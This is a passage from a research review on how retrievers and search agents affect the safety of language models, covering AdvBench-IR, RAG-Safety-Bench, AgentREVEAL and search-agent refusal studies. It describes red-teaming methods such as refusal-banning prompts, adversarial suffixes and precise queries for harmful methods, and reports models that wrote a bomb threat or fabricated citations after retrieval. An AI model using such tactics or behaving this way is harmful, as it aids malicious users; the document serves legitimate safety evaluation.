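*FollowIR* (2024) introduced a way to measure how well this works. Testers run a search with an instruction, then change the instruction so that some passages no longer qualify. A retriever that follows the new instruction should move those passages down. If a passage had rank $R_{\text{old}}$ before the change and $R_{\text{new}}$ after it, its score, called p-MRR, is

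$$\text{p-MRR} = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{R_{\text{old}}}{R_{\text{new}}} & \text{if the passage falls or stays in place} \\[2ex] \dfrac{R_{\text{new}}}{R_{\text{old}}} - 1 & \text{if it rises} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a passage about antihistamines ranks second for a question about pollen, and the user then excludes medication. If the passage drops to eighth, the score is $1 - 2/8 = 0.75$. If it stays second, the score is 0. If the word "medication" moves it to first, the score is $1/2 - 1 = -0.5$.

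Papers usually average these scores and multiply by 100. Weller and colleagues report that Promptriever gained 14.3 points on this measure and became much less sensitive to the wording of queries and instructions. FollowIR-7B, a model from the *FollowIR* project, averaged 12.2. These are improvements, but the scale ends at 100, so the models are still far from following instructions reliably. *Towards Better Instruction Following Retrieval Models* (2025) still uses the measure as the main test of its training method.

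*mFollowIR* (2025), a multilingual version of the benchmark, notes that a retriever can get a high score on NDCG, an ordinary relevance measure, by picking useful keywords out of an instruction without applying its conditions.

### Choosing among harmful passages

BehnamGhader and colleagues tested whether Promptriever's precision also helps malicious users. They took 50 varied AdvBench requests and had Mistral write ten new passages for each, each using different methods or materials. For every passage, a language model wrote a detailed query to distinguish it from the other nine. A harmless equivalent would be ten bread recipes and a query for the one that needs no oven. They added the 500 passages to the corpus and recorded the ranks of all ten related passages for each detailed query.

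The matching passage had a mean rank of 2.09, counting from zero, so on average about two other passages came ahead of it. If Promptriever had put a request's ten passages at the top in random order, the mean would have been 4.5, and passages on the same subject from the main test could have pushed it higher. The detailed queries clearly helped, but the mean doesn't show whether most matching passages ranked close to 2 or most came first and a few ranked very low.

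This precision could matter a great deal to someone with limited means. A general query may return ten methods that need equipment they can't get, while a detailed one could return the single method they can carry out.

It is less clear how much of the result comes from following instructions. The language model wrote each query from the passage, so the two share a lot of vocabulary. In one example from the paper, the query lists the headings of the passage's four steps in order. A retriever could match this query to its passage by the words alone, the shortcut *mFollowIR* describes. BehnamGhader and colleagues ran the test only on Promptriever, so BM25 might have done well too. A real user would have to write the query without having seen the passage.

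A test modelled on *FollowIR* could distinguish between the two explanations. Testers would change one condition in a malicious query, such as the available materials, and measure whether passages that no longer qualify rank lower.

### Queries that require reasoning

AdvBench requests are explicit about what the user wants, and passages that answer them tend to use the same terms. Some newer retrievers are designed for harder queries, where finding the link between question and answer takes reasoning. For example, a gardener might describe yellow leaves on a plant beside a new concrete wall. The useful passage may explain how alkaline soil keeps roots from taking up iron, without mentioning leaves or walls.

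The standard test of this ability is BRIGHT, which contains 1,384 real queries from fields such as economics, psychology, mathematics and coding, according to *QReason* (2026). Many come from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) explains that annotators found the correct passages for the StackExchange queries by following the links in good answers and collecting the pages the answers relied on. They then used Google to find pages on the same topic that don't answer the query. A retriever that only recognises the topic will therefore return many wrong passages.

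Scores on BRIGHT have risen quickly. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) lists an NDCG@10 of 14.5 for BM25, compared with 24.4 for ReasonIR-8B and 25.5 for RaDeR, which were both designed for reasoning-intensive queries. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) gives 37.1 for a 4-billion-parameter retriever and 63.4 for a system that adapts the query before it searches. The figures come from different set-ups, so small differences between them mean little. Researchers are also trying to build this ability into much smaller models, as in *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026).

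Such retrievers could help malicious users in ways that AdvBench-IR doesn't measure. Someone who doesn't know the name of a technique could find it by describing the problem it solves. Someone else could leave out their purpose and ask only about a technical difficulty, so that the query looks harmless. These are inferences from how the retrievers handle ordinary questions, and testing them would require malicious queries built the same way as BRIGHT's.

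In the results of BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, the largest ordinary retriever scored 14.9 on BRIGHT, about the same as BM25, but ranked the matching passage in its top five for more than half of the AdvBench-IR queries. So a retriever can do fairly well on AdvBench-IR with little ability to find the less obvious connections that BRIGHT tests. The response-based version scored higher on BRIGHT, at 20.2, but lower on AdvBench-IR, so a lower AdvBench-IR score doesn't guarantee that a retriever is worse at harder malicious searches.

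### How well the results apply to real text

No one knows how these retrievers would perform on a corpus of real harmful documents. BehnamGhader and colleagues acknowledge that retrievers may favour text written by language models, which would inflate the scores on AdvBench-IR. The format of the articles may inflate them further. Mistral wrote each one in response to a request and gave it a title, and the titles in the paper's examples mostly restate the request. Real manuals, forum posts and scanned books are messier, and their writers weren't answering a particular query.

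The corpus also contains little competing text. Wikipedia has articles about explosives and fraud, but few that give criminals step-by-step instructions, so a search for instructions will mostly return the passages that Mistral wrote. This probably explains part of the very high scores for "any harmful passage". On the open web, news reports, court records, safety warnings and thrillers would compete for the top ranks. But the web may also hold several good answers to the same request, which would give a retriever more chances to succeed, so the rate on real text could be higher or lower than in the test.

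A match in this test is not necessarily dangerous, because LlamaGuard checks whether a text is a harmful kind of content, not whether its instructions work. A model as small as Mistral-7B could easily make mistakes in a chemical procedure. Some AdvBench requests ask for a piece of writing, such as a fake news article, rather than information, and a user would more naturally get that from a generator.

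These problems affect the absolute scores more than the finding that retrievers return harmful passages for malicious queries. Even with millions of harmless Wikipedia passages to choose from, every retriever except DPR ranked a harmful one first over 90% of the time. Comparisons between retrievers are less certain, because some may be more biased towards generated text than others.

No independent group appears to have repeated the test. The 2026 results on AdvBench-IR come from a team that includes two of the three original researchers. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) studies corpus poisoning and altered queries in the same type of retriever, but not malicious queries. No AdvBench-IR scores seem to have been published for Harrier, Nemotron or Qwen3-Embedding, although BehnamGhader and colleagues have released their data and code.

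## What retrieved text does to a safety-trained model

A generator with safety training may refuse to use the passages it receives, so how often a retriever finds harmful passages doesn't show how often users get harmful answers.

Retrieved text can make a harmful answer more likely in two ways. It can supply information the generator lacks, such as a technical detail from an obscure article. It can also make the generator less likely to refuse a request it could already fulfill. Someone who wants a threatening letter, for example, needs no facts from a corpus, only a model that will write it. The first effect should grow as retrievers get better at finding answers. The second might need only a passage on the right subject, which even a mediocre retriever can usually find.

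### Passages that contain the answer

After testing retrievers on AdvBench-IR, BehnamGhader and colleagues gave the retrieved passages to three generators: Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma2-9B-Instruct. NV-Embed retrieved up to ten passages for each of the 520 malicious requests, and LlamaGuard classified the answers as safe or harmful. All three generators gave harmful answers more often with passages than without. With ten passages, LlamaGuard flagged 67.12% of Llama 3's answers.

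The prompt pushed the models to comply, so that figure doesn't describe ordinary use. It banned phrases such as "I can't assist with that" and words such as "sorry", "cannot" and "safe", and it described everything as hypothetical. Most of the retrieved passages also came from the harmful articles in AdvBench-IR. The test shows what a malicious user could get from Llama 3 with control of the prompt and a corpus full of harmful articles. It can't separate the two effects, because the passages both contained answers and dealt with the subject of the request.

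*RAG-Safety-Bench* separates them by asking each generator the same harmful question under four conditions: with no documents, with a Wikipedia article that contains the answer, with articles on the same topic that don't contain it, and with random harmless articles on subjects such as birds and climate change. The researchers chose the documents themselves, so retriever quality doesn't affect the results.

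The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write questions from Wikipedia articles detailed enough to help someone cause harm, and they tested 346 questions in 20 categories. A second language model checked the documents and found that the answer articles fully answered 200 questions and partly answered the other 146, while the same-topic articles answered none. A third model compared each response with the expected answer. The table gives the percentage of questions that each generator answered correctly, with a set of harmless questions for comparison.

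| Generator | Harmless questions, with answer | Harmful questions, no documents | Harmful, answer article | Harmful, same topic only | Harmful, random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90.1 | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.8 | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 84.4 | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 91.9 | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

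Every generator answered far more harmful questions correctly when given the right Wikipedia article. Llama's accuracy rose from 6.4% to 41.3%, and Ministral's from 26.0% to 90.7%.

Not every correct answer is harmful, and the safety judges flagged fewer responses than the table counts as correct. Some correct responses described historical events, and others presented the information as purely educational. The table may also overstate the increase, because a generator without documents can give a different but equally dangerous answer, which counts as wrong. The separate safety judgements still support the main point, since all five generators had their highest share of harmful responses with the answer article.

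Llama used the supplied document correctly for 87.8% of harmless questions but only 41.3% of harmful ones, so its safety training probably blocked about half of the answers it could have given. Ministral did slightly better on the harmful questions than on the harmless ones, which suggests that its safety training blocked almost nothing once the answer was in the prompt. These comparisons are approximate because the two sets of questions differ in difficulty.

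The researchers expected that generators better at using documents would answer harmful questions more often, but the correlation was negative (−0.70). With only five models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

The share of harmful responses generally rose most for questions on radiological and chemical weapons, explosives, drugs, assault, terrorism and cyberattacks. Many of these questions call for technical details that a small model may not have memorised. Ministral and Qwen also gave more harmful responses to questions about suicide and self-harm.

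### Harmless passages and unsafe answers

Most malicious queries to an ordinary corpus won't retrieve a passage that contains the answer. An and colleagues put their 5,592 harmful questions to eleven generators, with and without BM25's top five Wikipedia passages. Only 5.3% of the sets of five contained a harmful answer, mostly because accounts of famous malware can help someone write malware. The generators still gave many more unsafe answers with the passages than without them. The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 2 labelled unsafe.

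| Generator | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5 | 11.7 | 49.2 |
| Mistral-V0.2 | 8.7 | 19.9 | 60.3 |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5 | 2.7 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
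| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |

Unsafe documents were much more dangerous per question, but safe ones were so common that they preceded most of the unsafe answers. For Llama-3-8B, the overall unsafe rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by how often each kind of document set occurs:

$$0.947 \times 7.9\% + 0.053 \times 31.5\% = 7.48\% + 1.67\% = 9.15\%$$

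This matches the 9.2% that An and colleagues report, up from 0.3% without retrieval. The share of unsafe answers that followed safe documents is

$$\frac{7.48}{9.15} \approx 81.8\%$$

The model gave unsafe answers to about 418 of the roughly 5,296 questions that came with safe documents, and to about 93 of the roughly 296 that came with unsafe ones. If a filter had removed every unsafe document, and the model had then answered those questions unsafely at the same rate as the rest, the overall unsafe rate would have fallen only from 9.2% to 7.9%.

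The gap between 7.9% and 31.5% may overstate the effect of unsafe documents. Most of the questions with unsafe documents were about malware, one of the subjects on which Llama-3-8B was weakest without retrieval.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe documents and found two patterns. Sometimes the generator put harmless information to harmful use. It turned a document on how police track fleeing cars by GPS into advice on using GPS to escape, and it used a document on countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. In other cases the generator added information from its own memory, although its instructions were to use only the documents.

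A general habit of ignoring documents doesn't fully explain the second pattern. When An and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B random documents with harmless questions, it got only 0.3% right, so it rarely answered from memory in that setting. They suspect, but did not test, that a request to summarise sources looks unlike the examples in safety training, so the model treats it as harmless and uses its own knowledge to help.

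A single document was enough to change a generator's behaviour, and more documents tended to make it less safe. Letting generators use their own knowledge as well as the documents made almost no difference to how often their answers were unsafe. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in seven of 16 risk categories without retrieval and in all 16 with it. Some of these categories, such as political campaigning and tailored financial advice, are much less serious than weapons or malware, so an unsafe answer in this study is not always dangerous.

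Safe documents raised the unsafe rate for nine of the eleven generators. The exceptions were Zephyr, which answered many harmful questions even without documents, and Gemma-7B. Gemma-7B's low rate is misleading because the model was bad at using documents, refusing 22.2% of harmless questions even when the documents contained the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unsafe rate stayed below 1% with safe documents, and it had the highest accuracy on those harmless questions, so a generator can use documents well and still refuse most harmful requests.

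Retrieval can also make an attack less effective. An and colleagues tested two automated methods that add a string of text to a harmful request to make the generator comply. Strings that worked on Llama-3-8B without documents mostly failed once it had documents. Strings tuned to a fixed set of five documents did better, but adding the string to the query changed which documents the retriever returned, which weakened the attack. This problem doesn't arise when a user asks the harmful question without an added string.

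### Pages that argue against the request

If harmless documents make a generator more willing to answer, documents that condemn the requested act might make it less willing. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested this with AgentREVEAL, an experiment that pairs 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages. A language model scored each page from 1 to 5 for relevance and for stance, which ranged from opposing the request (1) to providing what the user wants (5). The main test used only pages that scored at least 3 for relevance.

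Eight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters received the requests with and without a page. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The table shows the average scores when the model fetched the page with a tool.

| Page | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Stance 1 (opposes the request) | 2.25 |
| Stance 2 | 2.73 |
| Stance 3 | 2.71 |
| Stance 4 | 2.71 |
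| Stance 5 (provides what the user wants) | 2.91 |
| Irrelevant page, all stances | 1.72 |

Even the opposing pages raised the average from 1.80 to 2.25, a 25% increase. In two cases, a model refused a request but complied after fetching a page that didn't contain what the user had asked for. Qwen-2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat. After fetching a page on how staff should respond to bomb threats, it wrote a detailed threat and added a note that such threats are illegal. Llama-3.1-8B refused to edit a Wikipedia article to say that Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas. After fetching a fact-check that rejected the claim, it made the edit and made up citations.

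The 25% figure needs some caution. The scale starts at 1, so a rise of 0.45 points is only about a ninth of the distance from full refusal to full compliance. The increase was also statistically reliable in only five of the eight models. The confidence intervals in Nawal and colleagues' paper centre on a smaller average rise, about 0.26 points, and for four models the published difference in average scores lies outside the interval, for unclear reasons. Opposing pages seem likely to affect Granite, Phi-4-mini and the Qwen models up to 14 billion parameters, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

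A page's relevance to the request mattered more than its stance. The irrelevant pages came from requests about malware for cash machines, the drug MDMA and a security flaw in Linux, and some gave full instructions. When a model fetched one of these pages for an unrelated request, its score stayed close to what it was without a page. So dangerous text loosened the models' safety training only when it was on the subject of the request.

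To find out where the harmful content came from, Nawal and colleagues examined two Qwen models more closely, using 100 requests for each. An opposing page raised the harm score for 26 requests with the smaller model and 28 with the larger. In these cases, about 90% of the three-word sequences in the response did not appear on the page. The responses usually shared more words with what the same model wrote when the researchers removed its tendency to refuse and gave it no page. This is consistent with the page leading the model to use knowledge it already had.

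The researchers also measured the probability that a response would begin with a word typical of refusals, such as "Sorry".

| What the model received | Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No page | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Opposing page | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Same page, harmful terms replaced | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Irrelevant page | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Replacing the harmful terms with neutral ones restored most of the tendency to refuse, even though the page still argued against the requested act. This suggests that the subject's vocabulary had weakened that tendency. The first word of a response is an imperfect measure of refusal, because a response can begin helpfully and refuse in its second sentence. Nawal and colleagues also report using 50 requests per model for which the opposing page had raised the harm score, but they count only 26 and 28 such requests in their other analysis, so it isn't clear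 how they chose the sample.

### How the page reaches the model

The same text can have a different effect depending on how the model receives it. Nawal and colleagues compared four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What happens | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| No page | The user makes the request | 1.80 |
| Inline | The prompt contains the page text and the request | 2.47 |
| Agent | The user asks the model to fetch a page and fulfil the request, in one message | 2.66 |
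| DEFER | The user asks the model to fetch the page, then makes the request in a second message | 2.44 |

Most of the increase came from the page itself. Placing it in the prompt, the arrangement closest to plain RAG, raised the score by 0.67. Having the model fetch the page added another 0.19 on average, although the difference was not significant for three of the eight models. The share of responses that scored 3 or higher rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% when the model fetched one.

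Splitting the task into two messages lowered the score in seven of the eight models. Nawal and colleagues attribute this to "commitment bias", meaning that a model that has begun to act on a harmful request by fetching a page becomes less likely to refuse the rest. They tested some other explanations on six models, using the pages that provided what the user wanted. Splitting the task lowered the score by 0.29, while putting an unrelated greeting before the combined request lowered it by only 0.10, so an extra message can't account for the whole drop. More unrelated questions between the fetch and the request had little further effect.

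The two-message arrangement didn't make the models less useful. On 94 harmless trivia questions, the average accuracy of seven models rose from 68.5% to 85.0%. But the arrangement still left the harm score well above its level without a page, so the order of events explains only part of the problem.

The effects were mostly smaller in six commercial models. The table shows how much an opposing page changed the harm score, and how much higher the score was when the model fetched the page and answered in one step instead of two.

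| Model | Change with an opposing page | One step compared with two |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet (3.5 and 3.7) | +0.07 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.22 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.39 | +0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.61 | +0.31 |
| GPT-4 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| o4-mini | +0.07 | +0.04 |

GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude refused nearly every request, whether they were given no page or an opposing one. The two Gemini models changed about as much as the open models, and DeepSeek-V3 was more harmful in two steps than in one. The figures for opposing pages exclude requests for copyrighted text. Opposing pages made four of the models much more likely to refuse those requests, and including them would probably turn the average change negative for all four. Excluding them makes sense if the concern is weapons or cybercrime, but the positive averages then don't apply to harmful requests in general.

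These results are consistent with what An and colleagues found for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose rate of unsafe responses barely rose when it was given safe documents. In the same study, GPT-4o's rate roughly tripled, from 3.6% to 11.4%, so being a large commercial model is not enough protection. Neither study shows how newer models would respond.

### Why the studies disagree

*RAG-Safety-Bench* found much less evidence that harmless documents are a problem. With same-topic articles that didn't contain the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave harmful responses about as often as without documents, or less often. Phi gave them slightly more often, and Qwen substantially more often. One Qwen response contained a statement that the documents didn't include the method for dispersing a chemical agent, followed by a list of steps for doing it. All five models were safer with random articles than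 with no documents.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the questions. *RAG-Safety-Bench* contains only factual questions, whereas the collections that An and colleagues and Nawal and colleagues used include requests to write harmful content. Their clearest examples are a speech, a threat and a false encyclopedia entry. A model willing to comply can write these without further information, but it may be unable to supply an obscure fact it doesn't know. Harmless documents should therefore have more effect on writing tasks, and a benchmark of factual questions will mostly miss this.

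The documents also differ in relevance. BM25 retrieved the best matches for each question from 20 million Wikipedia passages, whereas the benchmark's same-topic articles could be only loosely related to the question. For a question about an incendiary device, the articles were about non-lethal weapons, a rocket launcher and a mortar. If relevance to the request weakens refusals, these articles would weaken them less.

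Some of the documents that An and colleagues counted as safe may also have contained part of an answer. They labelled a document unsafe only when two language models agreed, then removed false alarms from the unsafe group by hand. They also checked a sample of documents, but this labelling method will tend to leave some borderline documents in the safe group. *RAG-Safety-Bench* puts articles with partial answers in the answer condition, where they make up 42% of the total. The 81.8% figure could therefore be too high.

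The judges could also account for some of the difference. An and colleagues relied on Llama Guard 2, which agreed with another safety judge 85% of the time. *RAG-Safety-Bench* counts a response as harmful only if at least two of three judges flag it, and these judges often disagreed. For example, ShieldGemma flagged 4% of responses about cyberattacks, while LlamaGuard flagged 24%.

Retrieval may also affect how often a judge is wrong. Nawal and colleagues compared Llama Guard 3 with their own scores and found that it wrongly flagged 7% to 9% of responses when the model had not fetched a page, and 21% to 25% when the model had fetched one. A long response about a dangerous subject is harder to recognise as safe than a short refusal. If Llama Guard 2 makes similar mistakes, some of the increase that An and colleagues measured is false alarms.

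Differences in the prompt explain less. *RAG-Safety-Bench* told generators to answer using only the documents, as did An and colleagues. Nawal and colleagues asked for a response "based on the content" and added a standard safety instruction, which should have made their models more cautious.

AgentREVEAL and *RAG-Safety-Bench* tested three of the same models, with similar results. Qwen-2.5-7B became more harmful with pages opposing the request in AgentREVEAL and with same-topic articles in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B showed no reliable increase in either case, although both scored somewhat higher for harmfulness in AgentREVEAL with pages that discussed the subject without opposing the request. These results suggest that harmless documents weaken some models' safety far more than others'.

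On safety, the finding about random documents shows only that a long prompt alone doesn't make these models comply with harmful requests. Models declined because the documents lacked the information more often with same-topic articles, and more often still with random ones. A generator told to use only an article about birds will decline to give instructions for a weapon because the article doesn't contain them, but it would decline to give a bread recipe for the same reason. An and colleagues saw this with Llama-3-8B, which answered almost no harmless questions when it had random documents.

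### What relevance means for better retrievers

Both effects depend on relevance, which developers train retrievers to find. A passage with the answer is highly relevant, and passages that weaken refusals seem to need at least some connection to the request. A better retriever could therefore make a RAG system more harmful without any change to the generator.

The effect on information is easier to estimate. For Llama-3-8B, An and colleagues found an unsafe rate of 7.9% with safe documents and 31.5% with unsafe ones. If *s* is the share of malicious queries for which the retriever finds an unsafe document, the overall unsafe rate is

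$$h(s) = 7.9\% + 23.6\% \times s$$

With BM25 and Wikipedia, *s* was 0.053. A retriever that found unsafe documents twice as often would raise the unsafe rate only from 9.2% to 10.4%, because harmful answers would still be rare among the results. The retriever matters much more when the corpus contains an answer to every malicious query. The top-5 scores on AdvBench-IR give *s* = 0.34 for DPR, 0.72 for Contriever and 0.82 for LLM2Vec, which would mean unsafe rates of 16%, 25% and 27%.

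These are only illustrations, because they combine results from different questions and corpora and assume that finding an answer has the same effect on every subject. Still, they suggest that the contents of the corpus could matter more than the choice between two good retrievers. They also show that 7.9 points of the unsafe rate would remain even if the retriever never found a harmful answer.

It is less clear whether better retrieval would raise that 7.9%. AgentREVEAL compares relevant pages with irrelevant ones but doesn't show whether a highly relevant page weakens refusals more than a moderately relevant one. BM25 already finds passages on the right subject for most questions, so a stronger retriever may add little. It could make a difference when the user's words don't match the subject's vocabulary and BM25 returns irrelevant passages. Because opposing pages led to lower scores than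 the rest, a stronger retriever could even reduce harm in some cases, for example by ranking a clear warning above a page that partly explains the method.

None of the four studies compared retrievers while keeping the generator and the corpus the same. BehnamGhader and colleagues used only NV-Embed to test generators, and An and colleagues used only BM25 and left dense retrievers to future work. *RAG-Safety-Bench* and AgentREVEAL deliberately fixed the documents. Nawal and colleagues came closest with a further test in which BM25 selected the five most relevant parts of each page. The average harm score hardly changed, from 2.66 for whole pages to 2.62, but every model still received text from the same page.

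A direct test would give several retrievers the same corpus and malicious queries, pass their results to the same generator, and record how often the results contain an answer and how often the generator refuses. It would also need a condition without retrieval and some requests that require no outside information. The test would show whether a better retriever mainly supplies more answers or also makes the generator less likely to refuse.

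## When the model decides what to search for

In the experiments so far, either the researchers chose the documents or the software ran a single search. In a search agent, the language model makes these choices. This gives the model more chances to decline a harmful request, but also lets it keep looking when the first results don't contain an answer.

### The search loop

The software gives the model the user's question and an instruction that explains how to search. The model then writes either a search query or a final answer. If it writes a query, the retriever returns passages, the software adds them to the prompt, and the model takes another turn. In the earlier notation,

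$$G(i \oplus q \oplus q_1 \oplus D_1 \oplus \dots \oplus q_{t-1} \oplus D_{t-1}) = \begin{cases} q_t & \text{if the model searches again} \\ r & \text{if it answers} \end{cases}$$

where $q_j$ is the model's *j*-th query and $D_j$ the passages that the query returned.

If someone asks how to launder money, the model can refuse before it searches. It can instead search for something safer, such as the legal consequences, and write about that. Or it can search for methods, read the results and then refuse. Refusing after the search still keeps the methods from the user, unless the product displays the pages the model found.

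The request can get through at the same points. A query that repeats the request retrieves text on the same subject, and Nawal and colleagues found that such text weakens refusals even when it argues against the request. If the first results are vague, the model can write a narrower query. It can also use a technical term from one result in its next search, so an agent might partly make up for a weak retriever.

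### Refusals with and without search

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with and without search. Four were small open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and one was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. One agent searched Wikipedia and two searched the web through DuckDuckGo. Some runs added a safety prompt with instructions to consider ethical and legal problems before writing a query and to check the answer afterwards.

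The table shows the percentage of requests that each model refused on SafeArena, a set of 250 harmful tasks that include misinformation, harassment and cybercrime. The Wikipedia agent and this web agent use the same software.

| Model | No search | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, safety prompt | Web | Web, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90 | 62 | 68 | 67 | 65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82 | 65 | 75 | 62 | 79 |
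| Gemma-3-4B | 88 | 63 | 79 | 61 | 79 |
| Mistral-7B | 86 | 57 | 70 | 57 | 55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75 | 68 | 70 | 57 | 73 |
| Average | 84 | 63 | 72 | 61 | 70 |

Every model refused less often when it could search. On XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts, the average refusal rate fell from 97% without search to 80% with Wikipedia and 78% with the web. On both sets of harmful requests, nearly all of the decline came from adding Wikipedia search, although Yu and colleagues describe refusals as continuing to fall as access widens.

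For the two agents in the table, the safety prompt recovered between a third and just under half of the lost refusals, depending on the benchmark. For the other web agent, which was built with different software, it recovered just under a third on XSTest and nearly two thirds on SafeArena. The prompt is worth using, but in most cases the agents still refused much less often than they did without search.

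A judge model rated the safety of each response from 1 to 5. With Wikipedia, the average rating fell from 4.9 to 4.5 on XSTest and from 4.5 to 4.0 on SafeArena, so many of the answers that replaced refusals were probably harmless. On 250 harmless prompts, Llama's safety rating was about the same with and without web search, which suggests that search reduces safety mainly when the request is harmful.

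The study also included "uncensored" versions of the four open models, whose tendency to refuse had been removed. Yu and colleagues write that search agents built on safety-trained models often behave less safely than these versions do without search. This fits their tests of social bias better than their tests of harmful requests, where every agent in the main comparison refused at least slightly more often than the uncensored version of its model.

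Refusal rates fell less for larger models. With access to Wikipedia, the smallest Gemma model (1 billion parameters) went from refusing 82% of SafeArena requests to 24%, while the largest (27 billion) went from 91% to 70%. On XSTest, the largest model still refused 94% of requests.

### Whether accuracy and depth matter

According to Yu and colleagues, the loss of safety is largely independent of how accurately and how deeply an agent searches. If so, a better retriever would not make an agent more harmful. Their evidence comes from three Wikipedia agents built on Llama-3.2-3B. The first ran one search and read one document. The second ran up to four rounds of search and retrieved ten documents in each. The third worked like the second but used software to optimise its queries.

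The researchers measured accuracy on HoVer, a set of factual claims that an agent must check against several Wikipedia articles. The first agent found 26.7% of the necessary articles in its top five results, the second 16.8% and the third 49.7%. On the harmful requests, most of the loss of safety appeared with the first agent, which retrieved a single document. Longer searches reduced safety only slightly further, and the third agent was often slightly safer than the second.

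The researchers measured accuracy only on HoVer, so these results don't show that accuracy is irrelevant to harmful requests. An agent that gets better at finding articles for fact-checking may still find the same pages as before when someone asks about explosives. In addition, the third agent improved through better queries, whereas a better retriever would rank passages more accurately for the same query.

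Another result from the same study suggests the opposite. In an appendix, Yu and colleagues tested the same Llama model with ColBERTv2, a dense retriever. Llama refused 36% of SafeArena requests, compared with 65% for the Wikipedia agent in the main test. On XSTest, it refused 68%, compared with 86%. The retriever could explain the lower refusal rates, but the two agents also run on different software, so the cause is unclear.

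The claim also seems to conflict with Nawal and colleagues' finding that only relevant pages weaken refusals. The two results could both hold if a page only has to be on the right subject to weaken refusals. A Wikipedia search for a poison will nearly always find an article about poisons. HoVer is stricter, because an article on the right subject still counts as a failure if it isn't one of those needed to check a given claim. An agent could therefore improve greatly on HoVer without retrieving more pages that weaken refusals.

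This explanation covers only a model's willingness to answer. Accuracy could still matter when a request depends on an obscure fact, but many SafeArena tasks are requests for content or actions that don't depend on one.

### When the agent can skip the search

An agent can choose not to search, which can make it safer than plain RAG. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Amazon and the University of Illinois, compared four arrangements. In the first, the model answered from memory. In the second, fixed retrieval, the software always searched with the user's own words. In the third, an agent could search up to three times or not at all. The fourth was an agent that the researchers had trained further, rewarding it only for correct answers to factual questions.

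All searches used BM25 on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses to the 313 harmful instructions in the StrongREJECT dataset.

| Model | Plain model | Fixed retrieval | Agent | Agent trained for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 31.3 | 70.4 | 52.7 | 63.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.3 | 51.0 | 27.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 8.8 | 17.3 | 7.9 | not tested |
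| Mistral-NeMo-8B | 1.9 | 11.4 | 11.2 | not tested |

Fixed retrieval adds passages even when the model would have refused on its own. Because the search uses the user's words, the passages also tend to match the harmful request closely. The agent can avoid both problems by refusing at once or by searching for something safer. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the agent's rate is what would result if 35.4% of requests went through fixed retrieval and the rest got no retrieval at all:

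$$0.354 \times 51.0\% + 0.646 \times 14.3\% = 27.3\%$$

This is only a rough picture, because the model does not choose at random when to search. It probably skips the search most often for requests it would have refused anyway.

Being able to skip a search didn't make every model safer. Mistral running as an agent was about as harmful on StrongREJECT as Mistral with fixed retrieval, and it was more harmful on a larger mixed set of 919 requests (12.7% compared with 9.9%).

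The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model shows that an agent can gain from search without becoming less safe. Its harmful-response rate on StrongREJECT was no higher as an agent than on its own, and on the mixed set the difference was within the variation between runs. Its accuracy on HotpotQA's multi-article questions rose from 25.1% to 37.5%. Larger models may be better at judging when to search, but one model isn't enough to establish this.

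The exact rates depend on the prompt and the judge. All the prompts told the model to support any user instruction, which may have made it more compliant in every setup. When Zhan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge instead of a smaller model, the rates for Qwen-2.5-7B rose to 35.4% for the untrained agent and 40.6% for the trained one. The increase from training shrank from 9 points to 5.

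Role-play and similar tactics in a request can raise the rate of harmful responses more than search does. On 500 requests that used these tactics, Qwen-2.5-7B gave harmful responses 81.7% of the time without search and 83.9% of the time as a search agent. The rate without search was already so high that it left little room for search to increase it.

### Harmful queries and harmful answers

Zhan and colleagues sorted the agents' responses by whether they were written without a search, after only safe queries, or after at least one unsafe query. On StrongREJECT and the mixed set, responses were harmful least often without a search and most often after an unsafe query. Across the agents, the correlation between unsafe search and harmful responses was 0.75.

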